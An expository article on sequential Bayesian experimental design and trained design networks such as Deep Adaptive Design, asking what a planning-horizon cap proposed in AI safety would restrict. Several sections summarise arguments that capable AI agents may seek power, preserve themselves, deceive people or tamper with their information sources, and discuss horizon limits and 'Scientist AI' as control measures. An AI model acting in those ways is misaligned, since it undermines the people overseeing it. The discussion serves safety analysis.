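# Experimental design policies trained on whole campaigns, and what a planning-horizon cap means for them

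## Sequential experiments, information gain and design policies

Bayesian experimental design is a branch of statistics that treats the choice of an experiment as an optimisation problem. An experimenter states what they believe about some unknown, works out how much they can expect to learn from each available experiment, and runs the one they expect to learn most from. Dennis Lindley laid the foundations in 1956, and psychologists, physicists, neuroscientists and engineers have used the method since. It is especially useful when experiments come in series, because the results so far can guide the choice of the next one. A whole series of experiments run to learn about one unknown is called a campaign.

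In recent years researchers have trained neural networks to choose the experiments in a campaign. The training happens in simulation and favours choices that gather the most information over the whole campaign, so a network can learn to give up some information now to gain more later. This is good for science, but it makes it harder to apply a proposal from AI safety to limit how many steps ahead an AI system may plan. These networks do no planning when they pick an experiment, so it is far from obvious what such a limit would restrict.

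### Measuring what an experiment teaches

Suppose a radio beacon is in one of eight rooms along a corridor, and a searcher doesn't know which. We write the unknown room as θ. Before taking any readings, the searcher assigns each room a probability, and these probabilities form the prior, p(θ). If the searcher has no reason to favor any room, each gets probability 1/8.

The searcher has a crude receiver that she can use between any two rooms to indicate whether the beacon is to her left. Her position is the design, ξ, and the receiver's reading is the outcome, y. The likelihood, p(y | θ, ξ), is the probability of a reading given the beacon's room, θ, and her position. Here it is 0.9 for a correct reading and 0.1 for a wrong one.

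She stands in the middle of the corridor and the receiver reads "left". Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each room by the likelihood of that reading given that room, then rescales the results to sum to one. The revised beliefs are called the posterior, in which each of the four rooms on the left rises from 0.125 to 0.225 and each of the four on the right falls to 0.025.

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of beliefs is. For probabilities p it equals −Σ p log p, in bits for a base-2 logarithm and in nats for a natural logarithm. Eight equally likely rooms have an entropy of 3 bits, which is the number of perfectly reliable yes/no answers needed to identify one of them. The reading lowers the entropy to about 2.47 bits, so it provides 0.53 bits of information.

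The searcher has to choose her position before she sees the answer, however, so what she needs is an average over the answers she might get. This is the expected information gain, or EIG. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a review of the field, write it in a form equivalent to this:

EIG(ξ) = E[ log p(y | θ, ξ) − log p(y | ξ) ]

E averages over unknowns drawn from the prior and outcomes drawn from the likelihood, and p(y | ξ) is the probability of an outcome averaged over the prior. The EIG is the unpredictability of the outcome minus the unpredictability that would remain for someone who already knew the truth. The subtraction removes unpredictability that comes only from noise. A coin toss is hard to predict, but its EIG is zero because knowing the truth about the beacon wouldn't make it any easier to predict.

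From the middle of the corridor, "left" and "right" are equally likely, so the answer has 1 bit of unpredictability. The receiver's one-in-ten error accounts for 0.47 bits of that, which would remain even if the room were known. The EIG is the difference, 0.53 bits. If the searcher moves so that only one room lies to her left, the chance of hearing "left" is (1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.1) = 0.2, the unpredictability drops to 0.72 bits, and the EIG is only 0.25. Hearing "left" there would give 0.78 bits, more than either answer gives in the middle, but it happens only one time in five, and the more likely "right" gives just 0.12.

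All of this depends on the model. If the receiver actually errs three times in ten, the reading in the middle is worth 0.12 bits, and the searcher could not tell this from her calculation. Rainforth and colleagues list this dependence as one of the method's shortcomings, but think it is arguably unavoidable when reasoning about data that do not exist yet.

### The conventional loop, and why it is slow and greedy

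In the standard approach to an adaptive campaign, the experimenter computes the posterior from the results so far, substitutes it for the prior in the EIG formula, finds the design with the highest EIG for the next experiment, runs it, and repeats. In the corridor example, after the result "left" at the midpoint, the searcher would next stand between the second and third rooms, where her beliefs again split most nearly in half.

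A pocket calculator can handle the eight-room example, but realistic problems take much more computation. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) tested the loop on two hidden sources in a plane, whose combined signal fades with the square of the distance. The loop took 8,963 seconds to choose 30 places to measure, or about five minutes per choice.

Part of the time is spent computing the posterior. For most models it has no exact formula, so a computer has to approximate it, and can start only once the outcome is known. Estimating the EIG usually takes even longer. For each candidate design, the computer simulates many outcomes, and for each outcome it runs a further simulation to estimate p(y | ξ), which is an average over all the values the unknown might take. Rainforth and colleagues report that for most problems the squared error of this nested estimate shrinks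 no faster than the amount of computation to the power −2/3. Cutting the squared error by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 1,000 times the computation, compared with 100 times for an ordinary simulated average. Foster and colleagues give the example of an opinion survey that tailors each question to earlier answers, where respondents won't wait five minutes between questions.

Faster computers would ease this, but the loop would still be greedy, meaning that it always picks the best next experiment as though no others were to follow. Foster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a line that someone must divide at two points into pieces as even as possible. A greedy chooser marks the midpoint first, and then the best it can do is halve one of the halves. The right first mark is at one third, which would be a poor choice if it were the only one. A far-sighted policy accepts a worse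 first step like this when it leads to a better final result.

The loss from choosing experiments greedily depends on the problem, and *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) shows that it has no upper limit. The paper's examples involve experiments that only prepare for later ones. Building a microscope, for instance, reveals nothing about a cell but changes what one can measure afterwards. In the examples, a weak measurement of a hidden yes/no fact is always available, but a perfect measurement becomes available only after a chain of construction steps. A selector that scores each option by the information it can yield within the next d experiments never begins a chain of d + 1 steps, because the first step scores zero and any measurement that reveals something, however little, ranks above it. The greedy loop is the case where d is one. Hassoon and Dredze constructed these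 examples to make the selector fail, and they say they have not shown that such long chains occur in real science.

### Design policies and amortization

A design policy is a rule that maps the history of a campaign, meaning the designs and outcomes so far, to the next design. The greedy loop is a design policy, though applying it takes a long calculation. A list of measurement points fixed in advance is also a design policy, but one that doesn't use the history.

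Deep Adaptive Design replaces the calculation with a neural network that takes in the history and produces the next design in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers). On the problem with two hidden sources, the network chose all 30 designs in 0.047 seconds on a lightweight processor.

The computation now happens during training, before the first real experiment. A computer draws an unknown from the prior, simulates a campaign in which the network picks the designs, and adjusts the network to raise the total EIG, the information expected from the whole campaign. It repeats this over a great many simulated campaigns. Statisticians call the result amortized because the network is trained once and then reused. This is most useful when the same kind of campaign is run many times, as with a survey of many people. Training also ties the network to the prior and likelihood used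 in the simulator.

After training, the network computes no posterior or EIG and runs no simulations, so any foresight in its choices comes from training. It is therefore important to distinguish three quantities that people might loosely call "how far ahead the system looks".

Search depth is the number of future experiments that a system simulates when it chooses a design. The training horizon is the number of later experiments whose results influence how training adjusts an earlier design choice. Campaign length, T, is the total number of experiments.

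In the two-source problem, T is 30 for every method. The greedy loop has a search depth of one because it simulates only the outcome of the next experiment, and it has no training horizon because it isn't trained. The network has a search depth of zero and, for the first design, a training horizon of 29.

### Why anyone would cap the horizon

A horizon cap limits how many steps ahead an experiment-selecting system may plan or be optimised. The motive comes from a wider worry about AI agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather power, and may deceive people in doing so. One way they mention to reduce the danger is to let an AI plan only over a short horizon, which would hamper its ability to form complex and dangerous plans. They also mention narrowing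 what it knows and what it can do, and having a second AI check its actions.

Such precautions are relevant even to a system designed only to gather good data. Over a long campaign, better instruments and wider access to data lead to more information, so a selector optimised for the whole campaign has an incentive to acquire them. Hassoon and Dredze count data access among the capabilities that a good planner should be willing to spend resources to acquire. Their short-sighted selector never takes the first step towards a distant capability. They present this as a failure, which it is for scientific performance, but a safety engineer might want that property. Bengio and colleagues raise a related risk, that an AI designing experiments could tamper with the sources of its information. Their remedy, which does not involve the horizon, is to exclude such tampering from the scope of the experiment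 and to model the AI's own computations as lying outside the world it reasons about.

Their 2025 paper mainly proposes a "Scientist AI", a system meant to understand the world without acting on it to achieve goals of its own. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing those theories. By design, it has no persistent goals that could drive actions or long-term plans, and no memory between queries.

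Such a system could still help to choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues propose that it sample candidates with a probability that rises with the information each would give about the competing theories. After a safety check screened out dangerous experiments, people would carry out or simulate the rest. There are too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training one network to generate them and another to estimate information gain quickly. They would train the estimator on synthetic data, made by drawing a candidate experiment, then a theory from the current posterior, then an outcome as if that theory were true.

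This is a near-greedy amortized selector. Each experiment earns credit only for its own information gain, not for what it makes possible later. The description of the generator does not present this as a safety measure and contains no rule against scoring whole campaigns.

The 2026 successors concentrate on other parts of the design. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, proposes limiting a system's goal-directedness and available actions while letting its intelligence grow. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument for one component, a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its training must never reward it for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains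 why with the example of a footballer who forecasts his own team's defeat and then throws the match to be proved right. Any agency the whole system needs goes into a scaffold, explicit code around the Predictor that people can audit. In *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026), the scaffold likewise develops plans while the Predictor estimates what would follow from each action. The "bounded deployment horizon" in *Safety from Honesty* concerns how to divide a risk budget among the answers the system releases, not planning.

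A design policy trained on whole campaigns could not serve as the Predictor. Training adjusts each of the policy's choices according to their simulated consequences, and the formal paper's requirement excludes training signals based on predicted effects as well as real ones. The policy would have to be part of the scaffold, and Bengio and colleagues leave safety arguments for agentic scaffolds to future work.

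No published proposal appears to cap the horizon of experiment selection specifically. The closest proposals concern AI agents in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes training that makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a set time limit. *MONA* (2025), which studies one such method, treats the length of the limit as a way to trade performance against safety. The drafters of a cap on experiment selectors would have to specify whether it limits search depth or training horizon. A rule allowing a search depth of at most one would stop the greedy loop from looking any further ahead, but it would not affect the trained network, which has a search depth of zero and a training horizon of 29.

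## Writing an objective for the whole campaign

Training a design policy for a high total EIG requires a way to calculate that total. The experimenter's beliefs change after every result, but most of the terms this adds to the calculation cancel.

### Adding up the gains

By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(y | θ, ξ) / p(y | ξ) in the EIG formula equals the posterior probability of θ divided by its prior probability. The EIG of one experiment is therefore the expected fall in the entropy of the experimenter's beliefs about θ.

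Let H₀ be the entropy of the prior and H_t the entropy of the posterior after t experiments. Given the history so far, the EIG of experiment t is H_{t−1} minus the expected value of H_t. Foster and colleagues add up these gains and average over the histories that a policy π produces:

total EIG(π) = E[ (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) ]

Every intermediate entropy appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, which leaves

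total EIG(π) = H₀ − E[H_T]

In the corridor, the first reading took the searcher from 3 bits of uncertainty to 2.47. A second reading, in the middle of the favoured half, lowers this to 1.94 on average. The two gains of 0.53 add up to 1.06 bits, the difference between 3 and 1.94. The cancellation also works when the second reading contradicts the first. If she stays in the middle and hears "right" after "left", all eight rooms are equally likely again, so the second gain is −0.53 and the total is zero.

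Applying Bayes' rule to the whole history gives the form that Foster and colleagues use for training:

total EIG(π) = E[ log p(h_T | θ, π) − log p(h_T | π) ]

Here h_T is the complete history. The first term multiplies the likelihoods of all T outcomes for the true θ, and the second averages that product over the prior. This is the formula for a single experiment with the whole campaign in place of the outcome. It contains no intermediate posteriors, but the average in the second term is still hard to compute, so training has to use bounds on the objective.

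### Why the best steps do not make the best campaign

The total EIG is a property of a policy, not of a single design. A design's value depends on what the experimenter does afterwards, which in an adaptive campaign depends on results not yet observed. Training therefore adjusts the rule for choosing designs. If the designs are fixed in advance, the total EIG is the EIG of one large experiment with T outcomes.

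The total is a sum of one-step gains, but the greedy policy, which maximises each gain given the history it has reached, doesn't necessarily maximise the sum. The first design affects every term, because it shapes the history from which all later experiments start and so can raise or lower the gains available to them.

Foster and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical example of cutting a line at two points. Suppose a point is hidden between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. Each cut reveals without error which side of it the point is on, but the experimenter must place both cuts before seeing either result. Together, the results identify which of the three segments contains the point.

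A greedy experimenter cuts at 1/2, which yields 1 bit. The best second cut then halves one of the halves, say at 1/4. It helps only if the point is in the left half, so it yields 0.5 bits on average, for a total of 1.5. A first cut at 1/3 yields 0.918 bits. A second cut at 2/3 then halves the larger piece, which contains the point with probability 2/3, so it yields 0.667 bits on average, for a total of 1.585. Compared with the greedy plan, this one gains 0.08 bits less from the first cut and 0.17 bits more from the second.

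The cut at 1/3 is good only when a suitable second cut follows it. If the experimenter follows it with a cut at 1/2, the total is 1.46 bits, which is worse than the greedy result.

The example works because the answers are withheld. If the experimenter saw the first answer before choosing the second cut, she could always halve whichever piece contained the point, so the second cut would give a full bit wherever the first one fell. Starting at 1/2 would then give 2 bits, the most that two yes/no answers can provide, while starting at 1/3 would give 1.918. Choosing greedily is harmless when no early choice can make a later one less informative. It can also be harmless when the answers are withheld. With three cuts, a greedy experimenter picks 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4, which is the best possible arrangement.

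A greedy policy can do worse than one that plans ahead even when results arrive in time. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, simulated a vehicle that moves along a line and takes two measurements of a chemical plume to locate its source. The air is still for the first measurement, and then wind carries the plume to the right. Longer moves incur a larger penalty. The greedy policy generally drives left towards the plume, then has to follow it back to the right. The far-sighted policy generally first drives right, to where the plume will be. Over 1,000 simulated campaigns, information minus movement penalties averaged 0.15 for the far-sighted policy and 0.07 for the greedy one, each with a standard error of 0.02.

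### Campaign length and the cost of experiments

Anyone who writes such an objective has to choose T, and the choice can change the best first design, which is 1/2 for one cut and 1/3 for two. The total EIG can't be used to choose T, because adding an experiment never lowers it. T usually comes from a budget, and it need not match the real campaign exactly. Foster and colleagues trained a network for 30 measurements of the two hidden sources, and it still beat the alternatives when they ran it for other numbers of measurements.

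Subtracting a cost for each experiment gives a reason to stop, but someone then has to decide how much money or time a unit of information is worth. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (Cheng and Huan, 2025) works through a case with an exact answer, estimating one number from up to four noisy measurements. The entries below are information in nats, minus costs.

| Cost per experiment | Stop after 1 | Stop after 2 | Stop after 3 | Stop after 4 |
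|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

If experiments are free, it is best to run as many as the limit allows. If each costs 0.25, it is best to stop after two, and if each costs 0.5, after one.

In this case, unlike in most problems, the readings don't affect when to stop, because each measurement shrinks the uncertainty by the same amount whatever the result. Cheng and Huan prove that, for any given way of choosing designs, the best rule is to stop once the reward for stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing. A simpler rule, such as stopping once the information gained passes some threshold, doesn't account for what later experiments could add.

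With a rule like this, the length of a campaign depends on its results, and only the maximum is fixed beforehand. A horizon cap stated as a number of experiments would therefore bind in only some campaigns. Penalties in the objective could also serve some of the purposes of a cap. A designer who worries about a policy acquiring instruments or data access could penalize those acquisitions, though a penalty deters only while it exceeds what the acquisition is worth.

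### Rewards at the end, rewards at every step, and discounting

A designer can reward a policy once at the end, for all the information gained, or after every experiment, for the information that experiment added. Shen, Dong and Huan (2023), in *Variational Sequential Optimal Experimental Design using Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both schemes give any policy the same expected score, because the intermediate terms cancel when the per-experiment rewards are summed. Subtracting the costs of experiments doesn't change this, and Cheng and Huan extend the result to campaigns that can stop early. Training may still go better with a reward after every experiment, since a single reward at the end can take many updates to influence the early choices.

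Rewarding every step favours the same far-sighted policy as rewarding the end of the campaign, provided each design gets credit for its own gain and all the gains that follow. The policy is greedy if each design gets credit only for its own gain.

A cap on the training horizon affects the two schemes differently. Suppose each design can earn credit only for rewards within the next three experiments. In a campaign of 30, an early design still gets credit for some information if rewards arrive at every step, but if the only reward comes at the end, it gets none and training has no basis for choosing it. Huan and Marzouk note that in the extreme case, a greedy method ignores the final reward, so anyone who wants it to gather information has to move the information gain into the individual steps.

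Discounting shortens the horizon more gradually. It multiplies each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. In the two-cut example, the best first cut under discounting is at 1/(1 + 2^γ). This is 1/2 when γ is 0, about 0.41 when γ is 0.5, and 1/3 when γ is 1, so the policy moves from greedy to fully far-sighted as γ increases. The cancellation no longer holds because gains at different steps carry different weights, so the objective depends on when information arrives as well as how much there is.

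Training can also use a discount that doesn't appear in the stated objective. Shen and colleagues maximise an undiscounted total, but they regularise a second network, which estimates future rewards, by including a discount factor γ in its training.

### What the campaign should learn about

So far θ has stood for everything unknown, but Rainforth and colleagues point out that it can also stand for a few of a model's parameters, or for predictions made with the model. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) separates the parameters of interest from "nuisance" parameters, which affect the outcomes but which the experimenter doesn't care about, and scores a policy by what a whole campaign reveals about the parameters of interest. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) targets one chosen causal quantity, to avoid running experiments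 on irrelevant parts of a large causal model. Shen and colleagues let the objective combine several goals, with separate weights for learning which model is right, what its parameters are, and what it predicts. If there are no nuisance parameters, giving full weight to both parameters and predictions counts the same information twice.

The target also affects how much foresight a campaign needs. Suppose the searcher's receiver never errs, but there is an even chance that it is wired backwards, so that "left" means right. If she cares only about the room, she learns nothing about it from her first reading, wherever she stands. But if she takes that reading at the end of the corridor, where she already knows which side the beacon is on, she learns how the receiver is wired, and a second reading in the middle then gives her a full bit about the room. If each reading carried any penalty, a greedy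 searcher would never begin. If her target were the room and the wiring together, the first reading would be worth 1 bit and even a greedy searcher would take it.

This example also shows why Rainforth and colleagues require the experimenter to update beliefs about every parameter, including those outside the target, when summing gains. A searcher who tracked only the room would forget what she had learned about the wiring, and the second reading would look worthless too.

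Experimenters often want information only because it helps them make a decision. Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) argue in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* that reducing uncertainty about parameters need not improve a decision, because only some directions of uncertainty affect it. In *ACTION-BED*, Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026) score a policy by the expected loss from the decision made at the end of the campaign. Total EIG is the special case in which the "decision" is to report a probability for each possible truth, and the loss is the negative log of the probability given to the actual one.

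Their clearest evidence that the target matters comes from a simulated pendulum, where a policy applies 50 small twists to learn three physical constants. They used the same method to train one policy to minimise ordinary squared error and another to minimise a weighted version that emphasises some of the constants. Each policy did better on the loss it was trained for. On ordinary error, the first scored 0.0060 and the second 0.0098, while on weighted error, the first scored 0.0049 and the second 0.0035.

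The gaps were larger in a test where the policy picks five small patches of a handwritten digit to look at. Deep Adaptive Design, trained to learn about the whole image, led to 81.8% accuracy in naming the digit. A successor called iDAD, trained to learn about the digit's identity, reached 95.1%, and Rossa and colleagues' policy, trained on the classification loss, reached 97.4%. The three methods also train differently, so the choice of target may not explain the whole gap.

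### Working backwards from the last experiment

Statisticians knew how to find the best policy in principle long before anyone trained a network to do it. The method is dynamic programming, which starts from the end. For every state of belief the experimenter might be in before the last experiment, it finds the best design and records the expected reward as the value of that state. It then moves back one experiment at a time:

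V_t(x) = max over ξ of E[ r_t + V_{t+1}(x′) ]

Here x is the current state, r_t is the immediate reward, and x′ is the state after the result. The state includes the experimenter's beliefs and any relevant physical facts, such as the vehicle's position. Deleting V_{t+1} from the equation gives the greedy policy.

Huan and Marzouk applied this to campaigns with continuous designs and outcomes. In one of their tests, the vehicle carries a precise sensor that it may use only after the uncertainty has fallen below a set level. Their policy accepted a larger movement penalty early on to get a better first reading, and it qualified for the sensor in about 55% of campaigns, against 8% for a plan fixed in advance. Its average net reward was 0.26, against 0.15 for the fixed plan. This is a small example of a policy giving up immediate reward to gain a better instrument later, which is the behaviour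 a horizon cap would be meant to prevent. Because the comparison is with a fixed plan, it doesn't show how often a greedy policy would have qualified.

The method did not scale, because the number of possible campaigns grows exponentially with the number of experiments and the state includes a probability distribution. Huan and Marzouk stored that distribution on a grid, which is practical for only one or two unknown quantities. They also had to approximate each value function from the one after it, so errors could accumulate as they worked backwards to the first experiment. Their longest campaign had four experiments. Even after computing the value functions, the experimenter had to update the posterior and solve an optimisation problem before each experiment.

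At that point the method simulates only the next experiment and uses the stored value function for everything after it. Huan and Marzouk stress that this is not greedy design, because the value function already accounts for the later experiments. But both this method and the greedy loop have a search depth of one, so a cap on search depth would apply equally to both.

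## Training a design network when the likelihood is known

Dynamic programming has to assign a value to every state of belief, which limited Huan and Marzouk to four experiments. Deep Adaptive Design (DAD, 2021) needs only a score for each simulated campaign. Its benchmark results are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the method. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) credits DAD with introducing amortized design policies, and *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) uses DAD's network for finding hidden sources.

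Foster and colleagues trained DAD by scoring whole campaigns. They rejected the most obvious way to get a fast policy, training a network to imitate the greedy loop, because each training example would require a full run of the loop, with its posteriors and nested simulations. Scoring whole campaigns avoids both, so the far-sighted objective also took less compute to train on.

### One training update

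For example, in the problem with two hidden sources, the computer draws a pair of source positions from the prior and does not give them to the network. It gives the network an empty history, and the network returns the coordinates of a first measurement. The simulator calculates the combined signal at that point, adds noise, and returns a reading. The network receives the point and the reading and picks a second point, and the process repeats until it has made 30 measurements.

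The computer then scores the finished campaign using the true positions and calculates how the score would change if each weight in the network were slightly larger. It averages these changes over many campaigns, moves every weight a little in the direction that raises the score, and starts again with new sources. After training, the weights stay fixed. In a real campaign, the network does what it did in the simulated ones, except that the readings are real measurements.

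For this problem, Foster and colleagues used 50,000 updates with 2,000 simulated campaigns each, for a total of 100 million campaigns and 3 billion simulated readings. In the doctoral thesis *Variational, Monte Carlo and Policy-Based Approaches to Bayesian Experimental Design* (2021), Foster calls the method extremely data hungry because it simulates new campaigns for every update and never reuses old ones.

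Because the computer draws the unknown first and then the outcomes, the unknown behind any simulated history is a sample from the posterior given that history. Each campaign therefore provides one posterior sample, which avoids the considerable work of computing a posterior during training.

### Scoring a campaign against rival explanations

The total EIG has two terms. When the likelihood is known, log p(h_T | θ, π) is easy to calculate, but log p(h_T | π) is hard because it requires an average over every possible value of θ.

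DAD estimates the average from a sample. Call the unknown that generated the campaign θ₀. The computer draws L more values, θ₁ to θ_L, from the prior, and works out how probable the same history would have been under each of them. The resulting objective is called sequential prior contrastive estimation, or sPCE:

sPCE(π, L) = E[ log p(h_T | θ₀, π) − log ( (1/(L+1)) Σ p(h_T | θ_ℓ, π) ) ]

The sum runs from ℓ = 0 to L, so it includes the true value. *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments* (2019) introduced the same bound for a single experiment, and DAD extends it to a whole campaign. The other L values always come from the prior, so the computer needn't update them as the simulated results come in.

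Suppose the beacon is in the first room of the corridor. The searcher hears "left" in the middle, moves to between the second and third rooms, and hears "left" again. This history has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the beacon is in either of the first two rooms, 0.09 if it is in the third or fourth, and 0.01 if it is in any of the other four. The average over all eight is 0.23, so the exact score is log₂(0.81/0.23), or 1.82 bits. A campaign scores well when its results fit the true room much better than they fit the alternatives. With L = 3, the computer compares the true room with three rooms drawn at random. If it draws the third, sixth and eighth, the average over the four candidates is again 0.23 and the score is the same. If it draws the second, fifth and seventh, the average rises to 0.41 because the history is as probable for the second room as for the true one, and the score falls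 to 0.98 bits.

Foster and colleagues prove that sPCE never exceeds the total EIG and rises towards it as L grows. The estimate is low because the average includes θ₀, which tends to fit the history unusually well and so raises the average. Leaving θ₀ out gives an upper bound, called sequential nested Monte Carlo (sNMC). For a single reading in the middle of the corridor, which is worth 0.53 bits, the bounds are 0.27 and 1.27 bits with one rival, and 0.49 and 0.58 bits with ten.

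Foster and colleagues train on the lower bound and use the upper bound only for evaluation, because the upper estimate can become arbitrarily large if none of the sampled rivals explains a history at all well, while the lower estimate can't. The lower bound is also safer to maximise, since a policy's true value is at least as high as the bound.

### How many rivals are enough

A campaign's score equals log(L+1) plus the logarithm of θ₀'s share of the summed likelihoods. That share can't exceed one, so no campaign can score above log(L+1), however informative it is. This ceiling is 6.9 nats for L = 1,000 and 13.8 nats for L = 1,000,000. Certifying that a campaign yields 20 nats would take about 485 million rivals.

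Foster and colleagues also prove that the gap between sPCE and the total EIG shrinks at least as fast as 1/L. Their bound on the gap is C/(L+1), where C is the average of p(h_T | θ₀, π) / p(h_T | π), minus one. But C is at least e^I − 1 for a campaign that yields I nats. At 11 nats that is about 60,000, so the bound is too loose to be of much use until L is in the tens of thousands.

In practice, a much smaller L was enough for training. On the two-source problem, Foster and colleagues trained with L = 2,000, where the ceiling is 7.6 nats, then evaluated the network with L = 500,000, where it is 13.1. The evaluation put the policy's total EIG at 10.93 nats or more. The training score could not have reached that value, but training only needs a score that rises when the policy improves. This fails if the score saturates. When θ₀ already takes nearly the whole share in most simulated campaigns,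 further improvements barely change the score, and the network has little left to learn from.

Using more rivals slows training but not the finished network. Foster and colleagues drew the rivals from the prior for simplicity, but they also describe a variant that draws them from a learned approximation to the posterior. These rivals are harder to tell from the truth, so fewer are needed for a tight bound.

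### Gradients through the campaign

Improving the network requires the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each weight. The method for computing it depends on the kind of outcome.

If outcomes are continuous, the simulator can draw the random noise before the campaign starts. Each reading is then a smooth function of the unknown's true value, the design and a fixed noise value. In the two-source problem, the logarithm of the reading equals the logarithm of the true signal plus 0.5 times a standard normal draw. Once the unknown and the noise are fixed, the network's weights determine the entire campaign, and standard software can differentiate the score with respect to those weights.

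Most of DAD's far-sightedness enters here. Write u₁ and u₂ for the design and outcome of two successive experiments, g for the score, and φ for the weights. The chain rule gives three terms:

dg/dφ = (∂g/∂u₁)(∂u₁/∂φ) + (∂g/∂u₂)(∂u₂/∂φ) + (∂g/∂u₂)(∂u₂/∂u₁)(∂u₁/∂φ)

The first two terms describe how changing the weights affects the score through each experiment separately. In the third term, changing the weights moves the first measurement, which changes the first reading and so the history that the network receives. The new history moves the second measurement, which changes the final score. Training can therefore favour a first measurement because of the second one it leads to.

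In a campaign of 30 experiments, a route from the first experiment to the score can pass through any combination of the 29 later ones, or none of them. That makes 2²⁹, or about 537 million, routes, and all but one pass through later experiments. The software computes the sum over all the routes without listing them, by working backwards once from the score through the campaign.

The score is another source of foresight besides these routes, because it covers the whole campaign. In the example of cutting a line at two points, the experimenter sees no answer before placing the second cut, so the first cut can't affect the second through the history. Training on the joint score still moves the cuts to 1/3 and 2/3, because the best place for each depends on where the other is. A developer who blocked the routes between experiments but still scored complete campaigns would not necessarily get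 a greedy policy.

Discrete outcomes need a different method, because a yes/no answer doesn't change smoothly when the question does. One option is to score every possible history and weight each score by its probability. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible histories, which is manageable, but 20 have more than a million.

The alternative is the score function estimator, which is known in reinforcement learning as REINFORCE. It samples histories and uses this expression:

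dsPCE/dφ = E[ s · d log p(h_T | θ₀, π)/dφ − d log Σ p(h_T | θ_ℓ, π)/dφ ]

Here s is the logarithm of θ₀'s share. The first term shifts the designs to make the outcomes of high-scoring campaigns more probable relative to those of low-scoring ones. The second shifts them to make the history fit the candidates as a group less well. Because s depends on the complete history, later results affect how training adjusts the first design here too. Foster and colleagues trained one network with each method on a ten-question version of their survey problem. Full enumeration reached between 4.07 and 4.09 nats and the estimator between 4.04 and 4.06, a difference within two standard errors.

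### A network that ignores order

A history grows with every experiment, while an ordinary network takes an input of fixed size. DAD solves this by using the fact that the order of the results doesn't affect the posterior if each outcome depends only on the unknown and on its own design. For example, a searcher who hears "left" in the middle of the corridor and then "right" at its end has the same beliefs as one who hears "right" at the end first and then "left" in the middle. Foster and colleagues prove that the best next design doesn't depend on the order either.

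They therefore split the network in two. An encoder turns each pair of design and outcome into a short list of numbers (16 in all three of their experiments). The program adds these lists together, and an emitter turns the sum into the next design. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the network doesn't have to learn that order is irrelevant. Every pair passes through the same encoder, so what it learns from measurements early in a campaign also applies to later ones. Foster and colleagues report that this works significantly better than training the network to learn that order is irrelevant. Before the first experiment the sum is zero, so every campaign begins with the same design.

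The networks can be very small. Based on its layer sizes, the network for the two-source problem has about 5,200 weights. These weights encode the whole search strategy but contain no plan or forecast that an inspector could read.

Representations other than the sum can also work. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAD to find which of many factors affect a process. Its model is simple enough that a few summary statistics contain everything relevant in the history, and the network takes those statistics as input. However, in a comparison on one class of problems, an order-invariant encoder that took in the raw pairs did better.

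### Three benchmarks from 2021

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on three simulated problems. The first is the search for two sources. The second is a survey that asks "Would you prefer £R today, or £100 in D days?", where the experimenter chooses R and D. The third is an epidemic model in which the experimenter chooses when to count infections. The table compares DAD with designs fixed in advance and with a greedy loop that recalculates after every result. Paired numbers are lower and upper bounds on total EIG. Times are for choosing all the designs in one campaign and exclude DAD's training.

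| Problem | Fixed designs (nats) | Greedy loop (nats) | DAD (nats) | Greedy loop, time | DAD, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sources, T = 30 | 8.84–8.91 | 8.78–9.06 | 10.93–12.38 | 8,963 s | 0.047 s |
| Survey, T = 20 | 2.52 | 4.45–4.54 | 5.02–5.12 | 25.3 s | 0.090 s |
| Epidemic, T = 4 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 | 1,935 s | 0.005 s |

In the source problem, DAD's network first places its measurements in an outward spiral. After a strong reading, it takes several more measurements nearby to pin down the position. A fixed plan has to spread its 30 points evenly, because nothing indicates in advance where to concentrate them. The bounds on DAD are almost 1.5 nats apart, so its exact total is uncertain, but its lower bound is well above the upper bound of every other method. Sixteen networks trained from different random starting points gave similar results, with an average lower bound of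 10.91 nats and a standard error of 0.014.

The reason DAD won by so much is less clear. The greedy loop did only about as well as a fixed list of points, which suggests that the loop had a problem besides its short horizon. After a few readings, the posterior in this problem can have several peaks, and Foster and colleagues suggest that the loop's approximation handled these badly. They give foresight as a second reason and support it with a two-step test against an exact greedy policy. The 30-step result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

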